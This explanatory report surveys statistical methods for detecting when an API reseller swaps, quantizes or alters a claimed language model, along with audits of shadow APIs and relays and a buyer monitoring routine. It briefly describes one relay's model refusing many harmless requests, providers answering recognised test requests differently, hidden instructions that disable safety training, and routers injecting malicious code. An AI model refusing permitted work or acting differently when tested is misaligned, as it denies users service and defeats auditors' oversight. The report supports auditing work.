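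A correct name is also weak evidence of which model is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues asked several models who they were, 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". When asked about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time, so these questions can't distinguish a 70-billion-weight model from an 8-billion-weight model in the same family. A one-line instruction telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA also made them much less likely to give their real names. Honest companies write similar instructions to give an assistant a brand name. The model name in an API reply is no stronger evidence, because the provider's software fills it in.

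### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as short fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects ten answers to each from both the suspect endpoint and the reference model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where every average is over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

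MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two suspect answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a suspect answer)

Suppose the only possible answers are "blue" and "green", and the reference model chooses "blue" 50% of the time and the suspect model 70%. Two answers from the reference model match 50% of the time, two from the suspect model match 58% of the time, and one from each model match 50% of the time. The MMD is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.50 + 0.58 − 1.00 = 0.08. If both models chose "blue" equally often, it would be zero.

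With real samples, the MMD is rarely exactly zero, even for an honest provider. To check whether a value is suspiciously large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the provider is honest, the real split is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. If 12 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.012, and a tester working at a 5% false alarm rate rejects the assumption that the provider is honest.

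In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77% against copies of models that were quantized or had a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, added to their text. The power varied a lot with the type of change. Commercial APIs usually return text instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. With text, the test always caught a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B but caught an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time. It always caught swaps between model families, and caught Llama 3.1 70B replacing the 8B version 75% of the time.

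They then audited 31 commercial endpoints from the summer of 2024, on which nine companies served four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

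The differences the audit found don't establish that a provider substituted another model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its answers to a sample prompt looked less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could cause.

### Ranking each answer

The MMD test repeats every prompt, which ordinary customers seldom do. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the suspect only once, and take the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Their procedure needs a local copy of the claimed model:

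1. Send a prompt to the suspect endpoint and save the answer.
2. Run the local copy on the same prompt 100 times.
3. Score all 101 answers. For every token, find its place in the local model's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm, and average these over the answer. An answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero.
4. Record the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the suspect's, splitting ties at random.
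5. Repeat for 100 prompts.

If the suspect endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 recorded shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest share. If the suspect model's answers are consistently less typical than the local ones, the shares cluster near 1 and ω² increases.

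Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every level of substitution, from none of the requests to all of them. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider added hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety training, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models, it was 0.05, the same as the false alarm rate.

Their test of live endpoints also showed that a small formatting difference can distort a text comparison. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral 7B in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in 19% of trials without that correction.

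### Reading log probabilities

Where an API returns log probabilities, the tester needs far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in changing batches, so they repeat the request and average each token's log probability. They then measure the average gap between two sets of results and get a p-value by shuffling results between the sets, as in the MMD test.

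In tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The MMD test did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model). Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

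Chauvin and colleagues also compared 189 live endpoints with their own earlier behaviour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights, where customers might expect nothing to change. When they asked some of the providers to explain, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. New server software can look the same as a new model in this test, so none of the 37 proves that a provider swapped the model.

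*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log probabilities. The paper's method detects model changes without them, using prompts for which two tokens tie as the model's first choice. At a temperature near zero, the model picks each token about half the time, and a tiny change in its weights breaks the tie. At temperature 0.05, for example, a gap of 0.1 between the two tokens' raw scores turns a 50–50 split into 88–12, which a tester can see from the output text alone.

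### Recognising a model by its habits

A fingerprint classifier compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models and picks the closest match. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap for security testers who want to know which model an application uses. It sends up to eight questions, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of 42 model versions. Some of the questions are about the model itself, such as the size of its training set. Models tend to give made-up answers to these, but the answers differ from model to model. LLMmap identified the right version more than 95% of the time, even when the researchers varied the hidden instructions and temperature.

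*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests models with ten kinds of task in four languages, limiting each answer to a single token. Its library of 165 models cost less than $35 to build. With about 120 requests, the equal error rate (the error rate when the threshold makes false alarms and misses equally common) was 10.6%. The full set of questions reduced it to 7.3%. These error rates are low enough for deciding which endpoints to investigate further, but too high for publicly accusing a provider.

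Fingerprints are meant to survive small changes to a model, so they can help check whether a model is Claude at all, but they are a poor way to check whether it is the full-precision version. One type of classifier had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues trained one and tested it on telling original models from 8-bit copies, it was right about half the time, no better than chance.

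### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most large models give the same answers about common facts, while a model's answers about very obscure facts change each time it is asked. For facts in between, a model gives a consistent answer that is sometimes wrong. For example, one model might always give the height of a minor waterfall as 94 metres when it is really 61, and another model would probably give a different figure. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, uses such answers to test which model is responding.

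The tester first asks the official endpoint to propose obscure numerical facts, asks about each one several times under different settings, and keeps only those with a stable answer. The tester then asks the official endpoint again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on three of 224 questions (1.3%). Because one run could understate this rate by chance, the tester uses the upper end of its 99% confidence range, here about 4.4%.

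The tester then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and counts disagreements, regardless of whether the answers are true. If the endpoint gives usable answers to all 224 questions, 16 disagreements are enough for an accusation at the 5% level, because an endpoint with a 4.4% disagreement rate would produce 16 or more only about 4% of the time.

Across 16 commercial endpoints, Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. They had no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. That result alone is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 17%, but another 28 tests in September 2026, on a larger set of models that included new releases, also produced none. On the original 16 honest endpoints, LLMmap raised five false alarms and the MMD test raised one.

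The methods differed much more when the researchers varied the set-up as an honest reseller might, with customer-support instructions, different temperatures or added documents. KBF caught all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 honest endpoints. The MMD test also caught all 60, but it flagged 29 of the 30 honest endpoints. Those flags were correct in a sense, since the added instructions do change a model's answers, but they make the test useless to a buyer who only wants to know whether a reseller is really supplying Claude.

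Fang and colleagues also tested endpoints on live relay platforms, whose names they withheld. On six platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the official ones, including two close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. In the most extreme case, an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the stored answers on 47.9% of questions, against 4.3% for the official endpoint. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, but the pattern fits the deceptive model claims that another team documented on unofficial "shadow" APIs.

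### When a provider diverts only some requests

Suppose the claimed model gets 90% of a set of questions right and a cheaper substitute gets 40%. A tester asks just six questions and accuses the provider if three or more answers are wrong. This test will catch a provider that uses the substitute for every query 82% of the time, and will falsely accuse an honest provider 1.6% of the time.

If the provider diverts only 10% of requests, it gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% right. The tester now has to tell 85% from 90%. For 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate, the number of questions is roughly

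n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

The 1.645 comes from the false alarm rate, the 0.84 from the power, and the 0.05 is the gap between the two scores.

| Requests diverted | Share answered correctly | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 85% | about 250 |
| 5% | 87.5% | about 950 |
| 1% | 89.5% | about 22,600 |

Halving the share of diverted requests halves the gap. The number of questions needed to detect the gap is inversely proportional to its square, so it roughly quadruples.

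Choosing better prompts helps far more than sending more of them. Suppose the tester finds a prompt to which the substitute gives a telltale answer 60% of the time, while the claimed model practically never does. If 10% of requests are diverted to the substitute, 6% of answers are telltale, and 27 requests give an 80% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% are diverted, the same chance takes 268 requests instead of 22,600.

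*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that tests a model by asking it for random digits and coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ. One might choose 7 too often, and another might avoid repeating a digit. A classifier scores how typical each string is of the claimed model, and unusually atypical strings count as evidence that a different model is answering. The tester first runs a small trial on known models to estimate how many requests the test will need. They fix that number before querying the service under test, so they can't keep asking until the result looks bad.

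IRIS also estimates what share of traffic the provider diverts. If tells make up 2% of the claimed model's answers, 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the suspect's, the estimated share is (20 − 2) / (62 − 2) = 30%. If the substitute is not in the tester's library, its tell rate is unknown, and the tester can only calculate a minimum share.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. With 30% of requests diverted, a test of 80 requests detected the mixing 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests, and the estimated share was off by about four percentage points. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because their answers were too alike. The omission is significant because some of those pairs were closely related models, and a cheaper related model is an obvious substitute. IRIS also did worse in the varied set-ups of Fang and colleagues,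 where it missed 12 of 60 substitutions and wrongly flagged six of 30 honest endpoints. KBF also needs a fairly large share of requests to be diverted. With two rounds of questions, it reached 95% power when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model in a similar class.

### Allowing for how honest providers differ

Some honest providers discourage a model from repeating itself, and others add default instructions, but few document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares an endpoint's answers with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of a single reference, and flags the endpoint only if none of them could plausibly explain its answers. The tester needs a local copy of the model and sends 200 ordinary prompts, once each.

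The local copy measures how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. For each answer, the tester adds up how far each token's surprise exceeds the model's average expectation at that point, then divides by the standard deviation that the model itself implies:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is its expected value, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score within a few units of zero.

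The tester then finds the temperature at which the sum of the 200 scores is closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which affect all the answers together. A substitute that handles one request in ten produces a few very strange answers, which still stand out after this step. The tester counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold, set by running the same procedure on local answers under every legitimate configuration. In two of the four experiments the threshold was five, so six strange answers out of 200 led to an accusation.

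Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and the highest false alarm rate at any of them was 6.9%. With 10% of requests diverted, the median power was 99% over 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request, and at least 69% in 13 of them. When long answers came from the previous Qwen release, running on its developer's own platform, the power never exceeded 7%, even with a quarter of requests diverted. The rank test and the MMD test had no power against 10% substitution after the researchers loosened their thresholds to tolerate the same honest configurations.

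The results depend heavily on the choice of configurations. Without the five that discourage repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in one experiment. The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions in 79% to 99% of audits, while endpoints serving 4-bit weights passed when answers were short. A buyer paying for full precision might want the test to flag the 4-bit endpoints and pass the one that adds instructions.

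### How far the 2025 verdict still holds

In 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method exists" for catching a provider determined to hide model substitution. They found that the MMD test caught 8-bit copies of small models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, when an 8-bit copy answered a fifth of the requests, the test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms. Comparing benchmark scores worked no better, because an 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a standard knowledge test and the original scored 78.2%.

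The 2026 results overturn much of this for providers that substitute a different model. Cai and colleagues ran their mixing experiment only with 8-bit copies of the claimed model, which are about the hardest substitutes to detect. API-TAIL usually detects a different model when it handles one request in ten, and KBF detects full substitution even when both models are from the same family.

The 2025 conclusion about lower-precision copies mostly still holds. Tests that use only text rarely detect 8-bit weights, and tests that use log probabilities work only when the provider returns them. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and server software. But a buyer can't tell from such a difference which provider is closer to the original.

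Such differences may not matter much to the buyer either. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of open models had drifted from their references, and found little connection between drift and accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. Gao and colleagues found a moderate connection on programming tasks. A flagged endpoint might do the buyer's work just as well, although the buyer is still entitled to what the contract promised.

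A provider may handle requests differently when it recognises them as tests, so a pass is evidence only about the requests the tester sent. Using new, ordinary-looking questions for each audit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that KBF can't guarantee security against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that fully understood it. Attested hardware would give stronger evidence, but only if the provider agrees to use it.

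### Open and closed models

When a model's weights are public, the tester can run a private reference copy, sample it as often as needed, choose every setting and read every probability. The tester can also run the model at 16, 8 and 4 bits to see which version best matches the endpoint's answers. This requires suitable hardware. An API-TAIL audit takes only two to eight minutes on one processor, but its models are fairly small, and many buyers cannot run the largest open models themselves.

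For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the only reference is the official endpoint. Testers can't use methods that need local weights, so they have to use ones that compare text or log probabilities.

| Test | What it compares with | Works on closed models | Requests sent to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Sampled answers | Yes | 250 |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Local copy of the weights | No | 100 |
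| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities from the reference or an earlier date | Only if the API returns them | 10 per test |
| LLMmap (Pasquini and colleagues) | Library of known models | Yes | 8 |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Official endpoint's answers | Yes | 105 to 681 questions, up to 10 per request |
| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | Sampled answers from known models | Yes | 80 to detect 30% diversion |
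| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Local copy of the weights | No | 200 |

Using an official endpoint as the reference costs little. One KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, plus the cost of preparing the questions, which was $7.07 for six flagship models. But the model behind the official endpoint can change. For example, Anthropic's servers can pass a Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8 if a safety classifier flags it, so a tester should avoid prompts that might trigger the classifier and check the model name in the official reply. The tester should also query the official endpoint and the one being tested on the same day, and prepare new questions whenever the maker releases a new version.

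A tester who suspects the official endpoint itself has no independent copy to compare it with, and can only compare its current behavior with its earlier behavior. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked, which is good evidence that OpenAI kept serving the same models but can't establish that they were the models OpenAI named.

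## What audits of model sellers have found

Several teams have used tests like these on companies that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that pass customers' requests to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini through their own accounts without disclosing the route. They attract people in countries that the models' makers do not serve, and people who want a lower price.

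### The shadow API audit

The team started with 2,113 papers with public code that two AI conferences, ICLR and ACL, accepted in 2024. The code for 92 of them called a language model API, and in 21 cases it sent requests to a shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, noted any new shadow APIs in those projects, and repeated the search until it found no more. This produced 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The team could not verify who ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time it finished writing. Because the search began with academic code, the list may leave out sellers that mainly serve businesses.

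The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three of the services, for a total of 24 endpoints. It chose these services, which it calls A, E and H, because they were popular and offered all the models it wanted to check. Between September and December 2025, the fingerprint classifier LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised.

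In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a small open model, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner behaved like DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched an older release. The other four matched a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller would normally lose money by doing this, but service A charged about seven times Google's price for one of the four.

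Fingerprinting may also misidentify the substitute. LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33% of those problems. The endpoints were therefore probably running something much stronger than GLM-4-9B, perhaps a model missing from LLMmap's library or GPT-5 with altered settings.

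It is hard to say how many of the 11 are false alarms. When the researchers set up honest and dishonest endpoints of their own, LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm. But Fang and colleagues found a much higher rate for LLMmap, at which 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight.

The largest drop in accuracy was at endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, through Google's own endpoint, but averaged 36.95% through the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. The resellers' scores were within one percentage point of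 each other, which would be unlikely if each had made its own changes. They may share a supplier or reselling software, since 11 of the 17 services ran on open-source reselling packages.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is answering. They call a mismatch a "deceptive model claim" without asserting that the seller meant to deceive, and they don't extend their results to the 14 services they did not test. The differences still matter for research that relied on these sellers. On one test of prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, the official Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

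### Why surveys find such different rates

Other surveys have produced much lower figures, partly because they counted different things. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 428 routers, meaning services that forward requests to model makers. The researchers bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, and 17 accessed cloud login details that the researchers had planted as bait. A router that does neither could still be substituting models, which is a different kind of dishonesty.

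The number of gateways that fail an audit also depends on the pass mark. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on official responses and applied them to ten commercial gateways, nine of which offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised 97% of responses from the official GPT-5 endpoint, but only 13% from the worst gateway. Eight of the nine gateways fail if the pass mark is 95%, five fail if it is 90%, and three fail if it is 50%.

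Fewer sellers are flagged when an audit requires the same result twice. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked questions that the official models usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong, and compared each relay's accuracy with the official endpoint's. They flagged nine relays for at least one model. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six of those nine were flagged again, along with two new ones. One of the new ones had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second it was 25 percentage points less accurate and sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, though it answered correctly on other attempts. An older model may have been handling some of its requests.

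The lowest substitution rate comes from BazaarLink, which itself sells model access. Its *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports signs of substitution at ten of 171 endpoints over two weeks in April 2026. Of the 149 endpoints with enough data, only two showed the repeated signs required by its stricter rule. BazaarLink ran 625 tests, an average of fewer than four per endpoint, so it could easily have missed sellers that substitute models for only some requests.

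| Survey | What it tested | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | Fingerprint matched another model | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Wu, Zhao and colleagues | 20 relays | Accuracy differed from the official endpoint, first round | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Lin and colleagues | Nine gateways selling GPT-5 | Classifier recognised under half the responses | 3 of 9 (33%) |
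| BazaarLink | 171 endpoints | Any sign of substitution | 10 of 171 (6%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 428 routers | Malicious code in responses | 9 of 428 (2%) |

None of these surveys used a random sample of sellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left out marketplaces that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, so they tested the part of the market where substitution is easiest to hide. BazaarLink benefits if buyers think reselling is mostly honest, and academics have an incentive to report striking results. None of the percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular seller is cheating.

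Price is a poor guide as well. Wu, Zhao and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time. The shadow API audit found no link between price and lost accuracy, but it covered only 24 endpoints. A low price is a reason to test a seller more carefully, but paying the official price does not guarantee that the seller is reliable.

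A relay that passes the test may still be cheating. Wu, Zhao and colleagues simulated relays that sent some GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged only 4% of relays that sent a quarter of requests to Luna, and 78% of those that sent half.

Buyers can also lose out when the model is genuine. One gateway in the study by Lin and colleagues seemed to lose earlier parts of a conversation that the official GPT-4o retained, possibly because it was dropping old messages to save money. Two others charged 8% and 63% more than their published prices implied. One relay tested by Wu, Zhao and colleagues reported 4,418 input tokens for a request that the official API counted as 36, and its charges matched its inflated counts.

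### Honest changes that look like substitution

Honest providers often change how they run a model, and the tests detect many of these changes. Some providers store the weights at lower precision or install new serving software, and the test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin can detect both. Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly.

A provider can also change a product's answers by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which a bad update or a rogue employee changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. In an early trial by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, removing an instruction about refusing raised Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. A tester who saw only the scores might have suspected two different models.

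Safety filters can have a similar effect. One relay's Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official endpoint refused one. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, the relay was no less accurate than the official endpoint.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is that a hosted model's name doesn't identify a fixed system. A security warning about ordinary software lists the affected versions, and anyone can check whether their copy is one of them. A hosted model's name only directs requests to a service. The provider can change the weights, system prompt, filters, settings or hardware behind it without changing the name, so a test result applies to whatever was running that day. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI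 reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before could not tell whether their results still held.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a code in some API replies that is supposed to identify the set-up that handled the request. Over two months in 2026, they sent 69,600 identical requests to six model names, four of which included a date and were supposed to be fixed versions. Each dated name returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies.

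This is good evidence that the code cannot identify a version, but weaker evidence that the models kept changing. Under the paper's definition, a name is unstable only if the systems behind it are materially different, and two codes might stand for two groups of servers that give the same answers. Chauvin and colleagues tracked OpenAI's endpoints and found no changes, which also suggests that a new code need not mean a new model. A buyer who treated every new code as a new model would get constant false alarms.

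### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

ChatGPT users exposed a router that OpenAI was testing in September 2025, which switched sensitive conversations to another model without notice, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A user's write-up, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, compared pairs of similar messages. "Distil that last reply for me" went to GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The write-up attributes the switch to the affectionate tone, but a single pair can't show which words caused it. Many paying subscribers were angry that they were not getting the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and OpenAI then confirmed the test.

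In 2026, OpenAI rerouted some users of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex after automated checks flagged possible cybersecurity misuse. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a statement that the company planned to add notifications, which suggests the rerouting began without them. OpenAI's help pages now describe a message that offers users a faster but possibly less capable model. API customers get an error instead, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. An error is more useful to a business than a silent switch because software can record it.

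Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in March and April 2026 although the models kept their names. Anthropic traced complaints about the decline to three changes. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. On 26 March it released an update that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a pause, but a bug cleared it on every turn. On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response. By 20 April Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three.

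Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but it could not easily distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. Each change affected different users at different times. According to InfoQ (2026), the word limits had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader test found that they reduced quality by 3%. The changes did not affect the API, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports, so checks through the API would not have detected them.

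### A monitoring routine for buyers

A buyer that depends on a particular model should check it regularly, testing the product its staff use as well as the API. The buyer first records the exact model name, the seller, the settings, its own instructions and the version of any application. It should use a dated model name if the seller offers one, because an undated name can move to a newer model in a planned upgrade and set off a needless alarm.

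The buyer then needs a fixed set of questions, called probes, to ask repeatedly. About 100 questions from the buyer's own work, each with an answer that someone can mark right or wrong, will show whether quality has fallen. A smaller set of fingerprint questions can help show whether the model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend publishing some probes so that others can repeat the test, while keeping the rest private and replacing them over time. If the public probes keep passing while the private ones fail, the provider may be recognising the public ones. Comparing the seller's input token counts with the official API's for the same requests can also help.

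For a baseline, the buyer runs all the probes several times over a week or two, at different hours, and saves the full answers. If possible, the buyer should also run them on the official endpoint, both for the baseline and at every later check, because official endpoints vary too. The official GPT-6 Astra's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% across Wu, Zhao and colleagues' collections.

Weekly checks are enough for most buyers, with extra checks after an announced update or a series of staff complaints. Single-token checks are cheap enough to run every hour. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest mixing a few probes into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests, which should also make them harder for a seller to recognise.

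The buyer should set the alarm threshold before starting. Suppose the model gets 90 of the 100 questions right on average, and the alarm goes off at 82 or fewer. An unchanged model will set it off by chance in about 1% of checks, or roughly once every two years if the checks are weekly. If accuracy falls to 80%, the alarm has a 73% chance of going off in any one week and 93% within two weeks.

A fall to 87% would set off the alarm in only about one week in ten. Detecting it reliably would take around 1,070 answers, or nearly eleven weeks of checks. Claude Code's word limits caused a drop of about that size and lasted four days, so this routine would probably have missed the drop.

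When the alarm goes off, the buyer should:

1. Run the same probes again with the same settings, before changing anything.
2. Run them on the official endpoint within the hour. If it has changed too, the cause is probably the model's maker and not the seller.
3. Read the wrong answers. A batch of refusals suggests a new filter, answers that stop halfway suggest a length limit, and missing knowledge of recent events suggests an older model.
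4. Check the seller's release notes, then send the seller the failed requests with their times and ask what changed between the last good check and the first bad one.
5. Move important work to another provider until there is an explanation, and recheck a sample of the work done since the last good check.

The seller may refuse to answer the fourth step unless the contract requires it to.

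## Tracing where a model came from

A monitoring routine compares an endpoint with a named model or with the endpoint's own past answers. It can't check a seller's claim to have built its own model, because that claim is about where the weights came from.

### Four claims about origin

"Trained from scratch" means the developer started from random weights and did all the training. "Fine-tuned" means the developer started from another model's finished weights and trained them further. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. The seller of a relabelled service has no model of its own and passes requests to a supplier, much as Presto did with Hi Auto's technology.

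A model can be both trained from scratch and distilled, because a developer can start from random weights and then train on another model's answers. A buyer who cares about both has to ask separately about the starting weights and the use of another model's answers.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Training logs, and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) going back to the random start | Weights that match another model's far better than chance allows |
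| Fine-tuned from a named model | Weights that match the named model's | Weights that match a different base model's |
| Not trained on another model's outputs | A full list of training data and its sources | An unusual preference for one teacher's wording, or large bills from the teacher's maker |
| Runs on the seller's own model | The model still answers with its outside connections cut off | Invoices from another model provider, or requests going out to one |

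### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two of them along with their connections does not change the model's answers. The random starting weights influence which unit takes on which role, and further training mostly preserves this arrangement.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from the same starting weights. It matches each unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on, but if they are independent, every order is equally likely. With only ten units, all ten would match in order by chance once in 3,628,800 tries.

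The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One related model, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of 37.5%. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The lowest of the 16 p-values for that pair was 0.027, and chance alone would produce one that low about a third of the time. Sharing data therefore did not make the two models look related.

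A seller can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units of a copied model, which leaves its answers unchanged. A second version of the test therefore compares two parts of each layer that a seller would have to shuffle together. It also works on models of different shapes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its output behaved like one on 141 independent pairs.

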